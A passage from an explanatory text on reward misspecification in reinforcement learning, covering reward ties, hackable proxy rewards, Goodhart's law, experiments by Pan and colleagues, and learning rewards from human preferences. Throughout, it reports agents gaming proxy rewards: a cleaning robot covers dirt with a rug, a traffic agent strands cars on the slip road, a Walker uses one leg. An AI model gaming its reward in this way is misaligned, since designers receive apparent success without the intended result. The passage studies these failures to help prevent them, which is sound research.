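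Only staying on the left earns the full 10. A tie at the exact maximum requires a state in which two different actions both lead to the best possible return, so whether one exists depends on which outcomes earn equal reward. Cart-pole has many such states, because a nearly upright pole survives a push to either side as long as the next pushes compensate. Below the maximum, different policies can always tie, whatever the reward, as long as the visit counts can vary in at least two dimensions. These ties matter in practice because training usually stops a little short of the maximum.

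The argument proves that ties exist, but not that they matter. For example, two policies tie if each makes a different harmless mistake once in a thousand steps. The important question is how differently two policies can behave and still earn the same reward, and researchers can only answer it by studying particular tasks.

### One-legged walkers and three-legged dogs

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) found a large difference in how agents walked at the top of the reward scale. The agents controlled the Walker, a simulated two-legged robot from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose rewards are typically simple measures such as height for standing and forward speed for walking. An agent trained on the suite's own reward reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. Another agent, trained on 200 human choices between pairs of one-second clips, used both legs and moved more naturally.

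The result shows that the suite's reward doesn't require a second leg. It is weaker evidence about why the second Walker used both legs, because that Walker was trained from the judgments of the researchers themselves, who knew what they wanted to see, and it had also gone through an initial phase of free exploration. Lee and colleagues don't report what the two-legged Walker would have scored under the suite's reward, so they don't quite show that the two gaits earn the same reward. They call the one-legged gait "reward exploitation", which is fair if the designer wanted a humanlike walk. But if both gaits can reach the maximum reward, the one-legged Walker earned nothing it couldn't have earned with two legs.

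*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) deliberately searches for policies that behave differently but earn similar rewards. It trains eight policies in a row for each task. The first learns from the task reward alone. Each later policy starts from a fresh network, has to earn at least 90 per cent of the best return so far, and gets an extra reward for differing from all the earlier policies in its average joint positions and speeds. A simulated dog trained to stand learned several ways of standing on three legs while still earning a high reward. A Walker trained to walk learned to do so with high knees and with its heels kicked up behind it. In the suite's own version of cart-pole, some of the later policies balanced the pole while the cart was moving, much like the creeping cart.

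Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, developed this into a method that trains all the policies at the same time. Each policy's reward is a mixture of the task reward and a bonus for being different from its nearest neighbour in the set. A reference policy learns from the task reward alone. If another policy's return falls below 90 per cent of the reference policy's return, the method gives the task reward more weight, and if it is above that limit, the method gives the bonus more weight. The ten policies for the standing task included standing on both legs, standing on either leg, holding the free leg forward or backward, spreading the legs and stamping. The ten policies for the walking task had a variety of gaits.

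Treating policies as tied when they earn at least 90 per cent of the best return is generous. Under the penalty of 0.1 points per metre, the drifting cart scores 450 out of 500, so it would just qualify, even though the penalty was designed to exclude it. The DOMiNO paper also suggests that its method may tend to find policies almost exactly at the limit, because a policy above it could still give up some return to become more different. The paper's gaits therefore show how much variety is possible when policies can give up a tenth of the return, but not how much is possible when they give up none.

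Lowering the limit usually let the method find more varied behaviours, but not always. In the walking task, policies could be less varied with the limit at 50 per cent of the reference return than at 90 per cent. Zahavy and colleagues suggest this may be because "half walking" is less stable than walking, so there are fewer distinct ways of doing it.

These policies earned rewards within about 10 per cent of each other on the original task, but some coped far better than others when the Walker was damaged. The DOMiNO paper tested them by altering the Walker's body and physics, and in one test repeatedly disabled two of its joints for short periods. After each change, every policy in the set ran for ten episodes, and the best was then measured over 40 more. With small changes, the best of the ten varied policies did about as well as a single policy trained only on the task reward. With large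 changes, it earned 1.5 to 2 times as much. Having ten policies to choose from doesn't explain this advantage, because a set of ten trained without the bonus did no better than the single policy.

However, policies don't earn the same reward if their behaviour differs in something the reward measures. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis searched for varied behaviour in six tasks without requiring every policy to be nearly optimal. They estimated the effective number of different behaviours in each collection, then multiplied it by the average return on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two-legged Walker, this lowered the figure only from 8.4 to 7.2, so most of the variety came with a high return. For the Half-Cheetah, it lowered the figure from 5.3 to 1.4. Many of the Half-Cheetah policies slid forward with subtle joint movements, which was new but slow, so they earned less of the reward for forward speed.

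### What decides between tied policies

A learning algorithm adjusts the network in whatever direction seems to increase the return. Switching between two policies that earn exactly the same return doesn't increase it, so the agent tends to keep whichever it reaches first. Which policy it reaches first depends partly on the network's starting weights. A network that happens to push right slightly more often than left may learn to balance the pole while drifting to the right, and once the pole stays up for all 500 steps, the reward doesn't correct the drift. The order also depends on exploration, since the agent can only learn from actions it has tried. It usually finds behaviour that takes one lucky action long before behaviour that needs several in the right order.

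Policies that earn the same reward once trained can earn different rewards during training. The drifting cart finishes its episode with only 40 centimetres to spare, so random pushes during exploration may sometimes send it off the track. A cart parked at the centre has far more room for error, and training would then favour it. The strength of this effect would depend on how much the agent explores and how quickly the exploration fades.

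The available evidence suggests that training from different random seeds favors some tied policies over others. When Zahavy and colleagues removed the bonus for being different in their 2021 experiments, every dog they trained stood on four legs, although each started from a fresh network and standing on three legs also earned a high reward. The standing Walkers varied a little from one network to the next, but much less than with the bonus. In cart-pole, agents without the bonus tended to move in only one direction, while the search with the bonus readily found the mirror image.

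The DOMiNO paper concludes that training on reward alone "finds the same policy again and again". Its evidence is less direct, because the researchers inferred this from how similarly the policies performed in altered surroundings. All ten policies also shared most of one network, which may have made them alike. Still, both experiments suggest that in these tasks some solutions are much easier to find than others, and that this matters more than the choice of seed. The easy solution may look normal to people, like the dog on four legs, or strange, like a Walker on one leg.

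Ten training runs may all produce the same behaviour because it is easy to learn, even if the reward doesn't require it. A search that rewards policies for behaving differently from one another is a better test of what the reward permits than repeated training.

### A robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, by Hilda Osei, sets up a tie more deliberately than the other experiments. It simulates a room of five by five cells, with four patches of dirt and one bin. The robot can move, vacuum up dirt, drop it in the bin, or cover it with a rug, and it can carry only one load at a time. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The bin doesn't count, so the reading starts at 20 and can rise to 24. The true reward is one point for each load that reaches the bin. Covering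 a patch raises the sensor reading by one, and so does picking up the dirt, whether or not the robot delivers it.

Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them in 20 randomly generated rooms for 40 steps each. One covered every patch of dirt it reached, and the other carried each load to the bin. The covering policy ended with an average sensor reading of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the carrying policy ended with 23.9 and 3.6. The sensor readings alone gave no reason to prefer the policy that cleaned.

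Osei then trained a neural network on the proxy for 500 episodes in one fixed room. On each step, the agent's reward was the change in the sensor reading plus a small shaping bonus for approaching its next target. The trained agent covered two patches and delivered nothing, ending with a sensor reading of 23 and a true reward of 0.

Osei attributes this choice to hiding dirt being easy to discover. It takes a single action, which a robot exploring at random will soon try while standing on a dirty cell. To deliver a load, the robot has to find dirt, pick it up, travel to the bin and drop it there, and it is unlikely to do all this by chance before its exploration fades. This is plausible, but discounting may also have favoured hiding. The agent was maximising a discounted return with a discount factor of 0.95, so a point that arrives ten steps later is worth about 40 per cent less. A robot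 that hides dirt can go straight from one patch to the next, while one that delivers it has to visit the bin in between and collects its later points more slowly. The two hand-written policies tie on the final sensor reading, but hiding probably earns a higher discounted return.

To fix the reward, Osei added a penalty of one for each patch the robot covers, and another penalty of one if it is still carrying a load when the episode ends. The training reward subtracts twice the total penalty. The table shows the possible outcomes for a single patch of dirt, ignoring discounting and the shaping bonus.

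| What happens to the dirt | Change in sensor reading | True reward | Cost | Training reward after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot covers it | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Robot delivers it | +1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Robot picks it up but never delivers it | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change in the sensor reading equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the patches over a whole episode shows that the total proxy reward equals the total true reward plus the total cost, which Osei calls an accounting identity. The total cost is therefore exactly the gap between the proxy and true reward. If a mechanism kept this cost from exceeding a limit K, the true reward could never fall more than K below the proxy. Osei proves this guarantee but didn't test it, since the experiment used a penalty and no hard limit.

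After 800 episodes with the penalty, the new agent also ended with a sensor reading of 23, but it had covered nothing and delivered two loads. Of the other two patches, it left one alone and was still carrying the other when time ran out. The paper's discussion describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but its figures include a penalty of one for abandoned dirt. The check of the identity also contains a discrepancy. Both agents started in the same room and ended with the same reading, so their proxy totals should match, yet Osei reports 2 for the first agent and 3 for the second. The mismatch doesn't affect the proof or the difference in deliveries, but it weakens the claim that the identity held exactly for the trained agents.

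The larger problem is that Osei changed more than the penalty. The repaired agent was also given recordings of 20 episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of the data in every training batch. The first agent had no such recordings and trained for 300 fewer episodes. The recordings seem to have mattered a great deal. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the agent's memory, and its true reward then fell back towards that of the unrepaired agent. Perhaps the penalty taught the agent to stop hiding dirt and the recordings taught it to deliver. To find out, someone would have to train one agent with only the penalty and another with only the recordings. The second would be especially informative about ties. If the agent hides dirt mainly because hiding is easy to discover, showing it how to deliver might change its behaviour without any change to the reward.

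The evidence is also limited to one room and a single run of each finished policy, and Osei makes no claim about other layouts. The identity depends on every patch having exactly one of a few possible outcomes, which real cleaning jobs rarely guarantee. The agent never received the true reward directly, but by the identity, the proxy minus the cost equals the true reward. Osei could write such a precise cost because she had built both loopholes into the room herself, whereas a designer who has never thought of a drifting cart cannot write a cost for it.

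### Policies that act identically

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, studied policies that behave identically and differ only internally, so these policies don't form a reward tie. In their task, a simulated taxi had to pick up passengers and take them to their destinations without running out of fuel. They computed a policy that was certain to complete five jobs, then trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, using the same data but a different random seed for each. The training did not use reward.

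To compare the networks, the researchers used a program that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely the policy is to reach it. Of the 100 policies, 82 always completed the five jobs and behaved identically in every state they could reach. The other 18, which fell into nine groups, all failed at least some of the time.

The researchers then estimated how strongly each input, such as the fuel level or the taxi's position, influenced each network's choices. Many of the 82 networks ranked the inputs differently, with some relying more on fuel than on the taxi's horizontal position and others the reverse. But the networks all did the same things equally often, so they had the same visit counts. Any reward that depends only on states and actions, including the true reward, would therefore give them the same return. The differences in ranking don't matter to a designer as long as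 the job stays the same.

Gross and colleagues took five policies that had behaved identically and required them to complete more than five jobs. With six jobs, three policies still always succeeded, while the other two succeeded 87.5 and 50 per cent of the time. With seven, one always succeeded, one succeeded 94 per cent of the time, one succeeded 18 per cent of the time, and two always failed. With nine, none ever succeeded. The sixth job took the taxi into states it had never visited, and visit counts contain no information about what a policy would do there.

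The two kinds of difference call for different checks. Anyone who watches the cart for ten seconds can see it creeping, even though its score is perfect. But watching the taxis complete five jobs, however many times, would not show which of them will fail at the sixth. Gross and colleagues didn't test whether the ranking of the inputs predicts which policies fail, leaving that to future work, so it isn't clear that looking inside the networks would show it either.

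## When raising a proxy reward lowers the intended result

In a reversal, the proxy reward gives the worse of two policies a higher return, so training moves towards it. Training may also settle on the worse policy in a reward tie, but the reward doesn't favour it. Both cases occur in cart-pole. Suppose the designer's true reward includes the penalty of 0.1 points per metre from the centre, but the agent trains on the standard reward. The drifting cart then gets 500 points under the proxy and 450 under the true reward, while a cart that stays at the centre but drops the pole at step 490 gets about 490 under both. The proxy therefore gives the drifting cart the higher return, although the designer would prefer the cart that stays at the centre.

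### Hackable pairs and a robot with three rooms

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward a hackable pair if there are two policies, A and B, such that

proxy return of A > proxy return of B, and true return of A < true return of B.

Two rewards are hackable if, for at least one pair of policies, switching from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Pairs that tie on either reward don't count, and either reward can be the proxy.

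In the paper's example, a household robot chooses which rooms to clean from the attic, bedroom and kitchen. A reward function is a list of three numbers, one for each room in that order, and the robot's return is the sum for the rooms it cleans. The table compares two proxies with a true reward of [1, 1, 1].

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
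| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true returns are 1 and 2, respectively.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable, which means only that a higher proxy return never comes with a lower true return. A policy with a higher proxy return cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, the attic and bedroom, and the other policy can make up at most one point of true return by cleaning the kitchen. But an unhackable proxy can still leave part of the task unrewarded. Under this one, cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 points, the same as cleaning all three rooms, although the true returns are 2 and 3. A robot trained on this proxy could earn the maximum and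 never enter the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a designer can leave details out of a proxy if together they matter less than any single detail it includes. This works when the rooms are equally valuable but can fail when they differ. For example, the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen might be 1, 1.5 and 0.9, with a proxy that leaves out only the kitchen. Switching from cleaning the attic and kitchen to cleaning only the bedroom then raises the proxy reward from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the true reward from 1.9 to 1.5. The proxy is therefore hackable even though it omits only the least valuable room.

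A designer might instead ignore small differences between rooms. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher return for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone (2 against 1), while the kitchen alone has the higher true return (3 against 2.5).

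Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation, called simplification. A proxy simplifies the true reward if it removes at least one distinction between policies without adding or reversing any. For example, [1, 1, 1] simplifies [1, 1.5, 2] because it reduces the eight different returns for the eight possible choices of rooms to four and never reverses their order. The unhackable proxy [1, 1, 0] does not simplify [1, 1, 1], because it separates cleaning the attic from cleaning the kitchen, which are equally good under the true reward.

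### Why almost every proxy is hackable

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it alone. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90 per cent of the time earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

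Skalse and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can use any policy, including random ones. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. They prove that every pair is hackable unless one function gives all policies the same return or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. Doubling every reward gives an equivalent function, and so does adding a shaping bonus that cancels out over an episode. Both methods start from the true reward, so they wouldn't help a designer who wants a proxy because the true reward is too hard to write down.

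The theorem holds because a policy's return is a sum of visit counts, each multiplied by a reward. Suppose one policy's visit counts are a blend of two others', with 99 per cent from one and 1 per cent from the other. Its return is then the same blend of their returns, whatever the reward function. A policy exists for every such blend of visit counts.

Suppose two policies, A and B, tie under the proxy, but B has the higher true return. Blending a tiny share of the policy with the lowest proxy return into B lowers B's proxy return below A's, but changes its true return so little that it stays above A's. The two rewards now rank A and B in opposite orders, which is a reversal. If B already has the lowest possible proxy return, then so does A, and blending a little of the policy with the highest proxy return into A also produces a reversal. A proxy with no reversals can therefore tie only policies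 that also tie under the true reward. The same argument with the two rewards exchanged shows that they have exactly the same ties. Without reversals, they also rank every other pair of policies in the same order, so they are equivalent.

The two carts at the start of this section show the same step from a tie to a reversal. The drifting cart and a perfectly parked cart both score 500 points. If the parked cart drops its pole ten steps early, it scores lower than the drifting cart even though it still comes closer to the intended result. Where policies can vary continuously, a designer must remove every tie between policies of different true value to rule out reversals.

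Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even when bad policies are excluded and only those with a return within a fixed distance of the best remain, however small that distance is. It also holds for policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove the theorem by another route and extend it to faulty simulators, where the reward is right but the predicted consequences of actions are wrong. They also calculate how large a reversal can be, measured by the smaller of the two gaps in return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. If the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.01 percentage points, no reversal can exceed about one point. With errors of one percentage point,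 a reversal can reach nearly 50 points. Small errors can have large effects because they accumulate over many steps, so long tasks are more vulnerable than short ones.

### Choosing from a finite list

The result is different if the agent has only a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed choices of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exists in this case. They prove this by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite. The ranking of two policies must eventually reverse, and they must tie before it does. At the first such tie, the reward function has a new tie but no reversals.

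Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that this theorem needs one more condition. With only two policies, a reward either ranks them in the same order as the true reward (equivalent), ranks them in the opposite order (hackable) or ties them (constant). More generally, the theorem fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the correction minor because most lists of policies meet the condition.

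The theorem offers a designer little practical help because its proof that a safe proxy exists starts from the true reward, which the designer couldn't write down. A simplification may not exist. For example, if the true reward is [1, 1, 1], a simplification would have to give the three rooms equal rewards, so it could only multiply the true reward by a constant.

### Whether a possible reversal matters

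A proxy reward and a true reward count as hackable if they rank just two of infinitely many policies in opposite orders, even if training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might in principle have a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty. That policy makes the rewards hackable because its proxy return is low and its true return is high, but the robot is very unlikely to find it while learning to wash dishes.

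They reply that nobody can yet predict which policies training will pass through. Reinforcement learning with neural networks often stops at suboptimal policies, and a better search can suddenly produce a very different one, such as the cartwheeling Half-Cheetah. They add that some policies with low proxy and high true returns matter because, if such a policy is simple, the agent may find it early in training, and the designer may start to trust the proxy just before further training makes the behaviour worse. They agree that a hackable pair is far from certain to cause trouble, and suggest that later work ignore small reversals or weight each one by how likely training is to encounter it.

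The reply justifies the definition as a standard for guarantees, because a guarantee that no training process can go wrong has to cover unlikely policies too. The definition is much less useful as a warning, since it applies to nearly every proxy and so can't help a designer choose between two of them.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a narrower definition, which uses a "base policy" to represent ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of any policy that maximises it.

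Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy cleans each room with a probability of one half, for an average true return of 1.5. Both proxies in the table qualify, with correlations of 0.58 for [1, 0, 0] and 0.82 for [1, 1, 0]. The robot can maximise [1, 0, 0] by cleaning only the attic, which lowers the true return to 1, so that proxy is hackable. Maximising [1, 1, 0] always gives a true return of at least 2, so that proxy is not hackable, even if the robot can act at random.

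But if the base policy cleans each room 90 per cent of the time, its average true return is 2.7, and [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable because the robot can earn the maximum proxy reward without cleaning the kitchen. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable even if only some of the policies that maximise it are worse than the base policy. Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on the base policy, which is reasonable for a designer who has a working system and wants to avoid making it worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on it.

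### Goodhart's law and the shape of the policy space

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, Karwowski and colleagues use the term for cases where the true return first rises and then falls as training optimizes the proxy more strongly.

The researchers looked for this pattern in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 cells and random environments with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. They then computed policies that ranged from nearly random to nearly perfect under the proxy. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell as the policies got better at the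 proxy. Most drops were small, and they tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward. The 19.3 per cent figure can't be applied to ordinary reward design, because nobody chose these proxies to represent a task.

Their explanation is geometric. The possible visit counts form a shape with flat sides, and each policy is a point in it. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and policies further along that direction have higher returns. Moving at right angles to the proxy's direction leaves the proxy return unchanged, so two policies separated by such a move are tied on the proxy.

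Suppose the proxy is the distance a walker has gone north, and the true reward is the distance north plus twice the distance east. The directions in which the two rewards rise fastest are about 63 degrees apart. A walker trying only to increase the proxy goes straight north. After 10 metres, both rewards have risen by 10. The walker then meets a wall that runs north-west and follows it, because this is now the fastest way to go further north. Another 5 metres north also takes the walker 5 metres west. The proxy rises to 15, while the true reward falls from 10 to 5.

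The effect on the true reward depends on the wall's direction. If the wall had run north-east, the same 5 metres north would have raised the true reward from 10 to 25. Before the walker reaches a wall, following a proxy within 90 degrees of the true reward always raises the true reward. Each wall forces a turn, and the path never turns back towards the proxy's direction, so the risk of moving against the true reward grows as training continues. The same proxy can therefore raise the true reward early in training and lower it later.

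Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop. A designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ can stop training when

(gain in proxy return) ÷ (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward).

The length is measured within the space of possible visit counts, and in the walking example it is 1. Walking north raises the proxy by 1 metre per metre walked, and following either wall raises it by 0.71. If θ is 63 degrees, the threshold is 0.89, so the walker stops at the wall. Stopping avoids the loss along the north-west wall but also gives up the large gain along the north-east one, because the rule must be safe for every true reward within the angle. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.5 and the walker can safely continue.

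The rule prevented every drop in the researchers' experiments, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment. It also gives no guarantee if the chosen angle θ is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with occasional measurements of the true reward, such as expert judgements. This could work for a known concern, but not for one that neither the designer nor the expert has thought of.

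### Nine proxies in four larger environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested proxy rewards on tasks closer to real applications. One agent controlled some of the cars on a highway, one set social-distancing rules during a simulated COVID epidemic, one gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and one played the Atari game Riverraid. These environments are much larger than simple control tasks. The traffic simulator, for example, has many interacting cars, and the agent sees only the ones it controls and their immediate neighbours.

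The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies and divided them into three kinds. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to represent the same goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with an error of scope measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

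| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
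| COVID | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, four of them through a sudden change in behaviour. Misweighting lowered the true reward in one case out of four, and ontological errors lowered it in three out of four. Nine proxies are too few to show that wrong weights are safer than wrong quantities, and the researchers chose how severe each error was.

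The main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural network. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and, under the five harmful proxies, less true reward. In the traffic task with speed as the proxy, small networks let their car join the highway, which briefly slowed the traffic already there. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars on the highway kept moving quickly. This raised average speed, but it also raised average commuting time because the passengers on the slip road were stuck. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included a penalty for the political damage of restricting people before they could see many infections.

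Krakovna and colleagues claim that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, and these results provide some of the evidence that claim lacked. They also suggest that a designer can't always predict problems from a trend, since a slightly larger network may behave quite differently. But in Riverraid with the penalty for shooting, larger networks steered better and survived longer, which raised the true reward as well as the proxy.

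The researchers also varied other kinds of capability. In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy return stayed roughly constant while the true return fell. More frequent testing for infection in the COVID task had a similar but smaller effect. Since the proxy return hardly changed in either task, a higher proxy return doesn't seem to explain the lower true return. Instead, the agent's precision seems to have influenced which of several policies with similar proxy returns it learned, and the more precise agents learned policies with lower true returns.

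The count of five seems to reflect only network size. The Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement counts as harmless in the table, but when an agent trained on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell, as in Goodhart's law.

The insulin result depends on an unusual choice of true reward. Pan and colleagues trained the agent to reduce the patient's health risk and then judged it by the expected cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient who can't afford much insulin. Larger networks made treatment more expensive by using more insulin, but they also reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, so many designers would call the result a success.

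### Later evidence

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated three of these tasks but swapped the rewards in the insulin task, so that low cost was the proxy and health was the true reward. They compared a sensible base policy with policies trained on the proxy alone, using five random seeds. All true returns in the table are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy |
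|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |

The proxies were positively correlated with the true reward under the base policies in every task, yet optimising them made the results much worse. This confirms that the harm doesn't depend on a single unusual run. The comparison was between training methods, so it doesn't test whether the harm appears suddenly as networks grow.

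Pan and colleagues had already found that, in most of the cases they examined, the proxy and true returns were positively correlated across a trained policy's own episodes even when that policy had a low true return. Such a correlation means that the policy's better episodes tend to be better on both measures, but a different policy could still have been better overall.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in an abstract model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy does worse than an agent with no information about the goal, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. With less information, some proxy can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". This agrees with the traffic experiment, where small networks behaved acceptably under a faulty reward,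 but it doesn't give the capability limit for a particular task.

The size of the possible error also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result about choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy that equals the true value plus an error. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and further optimisation becomes useless or, in the worst case, harmful. The overflow that gave Feldt's aircraft-stopping software a perfect score was an extreme error of this kind. Under the true reward given at the start of this section, the drifting cart can do much less damage, because even at the edge of the track the proxy overstates its performance by only 0.24 points per step.

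## How a scripted rule stands in for human feedback

A designer can learn a reward from people's judgments instead of writing it, as OpenAI and DeepMind did in the gripper case. Much research on this method replaces these people with a scripted teacher, a program that judges the agent's behaviour by a fixed rule. The rule is usually the task's written reward, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

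### Learning a reward from comparisons

In Christiano and colleagues' method, the agent acts under its current policy while the computer records what happens. The computer cuts short clips from the recordings, 1.5 seconds long in the robot tasks, and shows them in pairs to a person. The person can answer that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, they are equal, or it is impossible to tell. The computer discards the "impossible to tell" answers and stores each of the others as a preference label, which is a pair of numbers: (1, 0) if the left clip is better, (0, 1) if the right clip is better, and (0.5, 0.5) if they are equal.

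The computer then fits a reward model to the labels. This is a neural network that takes a situation and an action and gives a number. The labels contain no rewards, only choices, so the fitting needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the model's rewards over clips A and B, the probability that the person chooses A is

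P(A) = exp(R(A)) ÷ [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. If A's total is higher by 2, the formula predicts that the person will choose A 88 per cent of the time. If the totals are equal, it predicts 50 per cent, and if A's is higher by 5, more than 99 per cent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

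Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. When A's total is 2 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B, so a surprising answer changes the model more than an expected one. If the person called the clips equal, the penalty is the average of the two, 1.13. This penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the clips have the same total, so an "equal" label pulls the two totals together.

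Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the model's rewards. As the policy changes, it reaches new situations, which supply new clips for the person to judge. The cycle then repeats. Without new labels, the model can go badly wrong, as in the endless Pong rallies. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. The rate of new labels then fell, reaching half its initial value after two million steps.

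Christiano and colleagues refined the method by fitting three networks to different random samples of the labels, averaging their rewards, and asking about the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 88 per cent above to 84.

Under the formula, adding the same amount to the reward for every step does not affect a comparison between two equally long clips, because both totals rise equally. Such comparisons therefore cannot determine whether the agent should earn +0.1 or −0.1 for an ordinary step.

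### Why researchers replace the person

Human labels are affordable for a single training run. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Research requires many more runs. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for algorithms that learn from preferences, uses up to 20,000 labels per run on robot-arm tasks and ten runs for each condition. At four seconds per label, one such run would need 22 hours of uninterrupted judging and ten would need more than 220, whereas a program can produce each label immediately.

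Experiments are also easier to repeat when a program gives the feedback. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs per robot task with scripted labels but had only one run per task with human labels. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that tests with only a few people can lead to false conclusions by chance. *CueLearner* (2025) uses programs for most of its feedback, on the grounds that human annotators would be impractical for so many experiments and random seeds.

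The third reason is that a scripted teacher lets researchers measure how well a policy satisfies the teacher's reward function. As Lee and colleagues point out, they can't calculate this for a human teacher because they have no access to the reward function in a person's head. With a scripted teacher they know the reward exactly, so they can divide the return of an agent trained on the teacher's labels by the return of an agent trained directly on that reward. A result near 1 means the labels were nearly as useful as the reward itself.

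### The B-Pref teacher, line by line

Earlier studies mostly used a scripted teacher that always chose the clip with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic because people make errors, so they wrote a scripted teacher with adjustable faults. Suppose this teacher receives two three-step clips. Clip A earns rewards of 4, 2 and 0, for a total of 6, and clip B earns 0, 1 and 3, for a total of 4.

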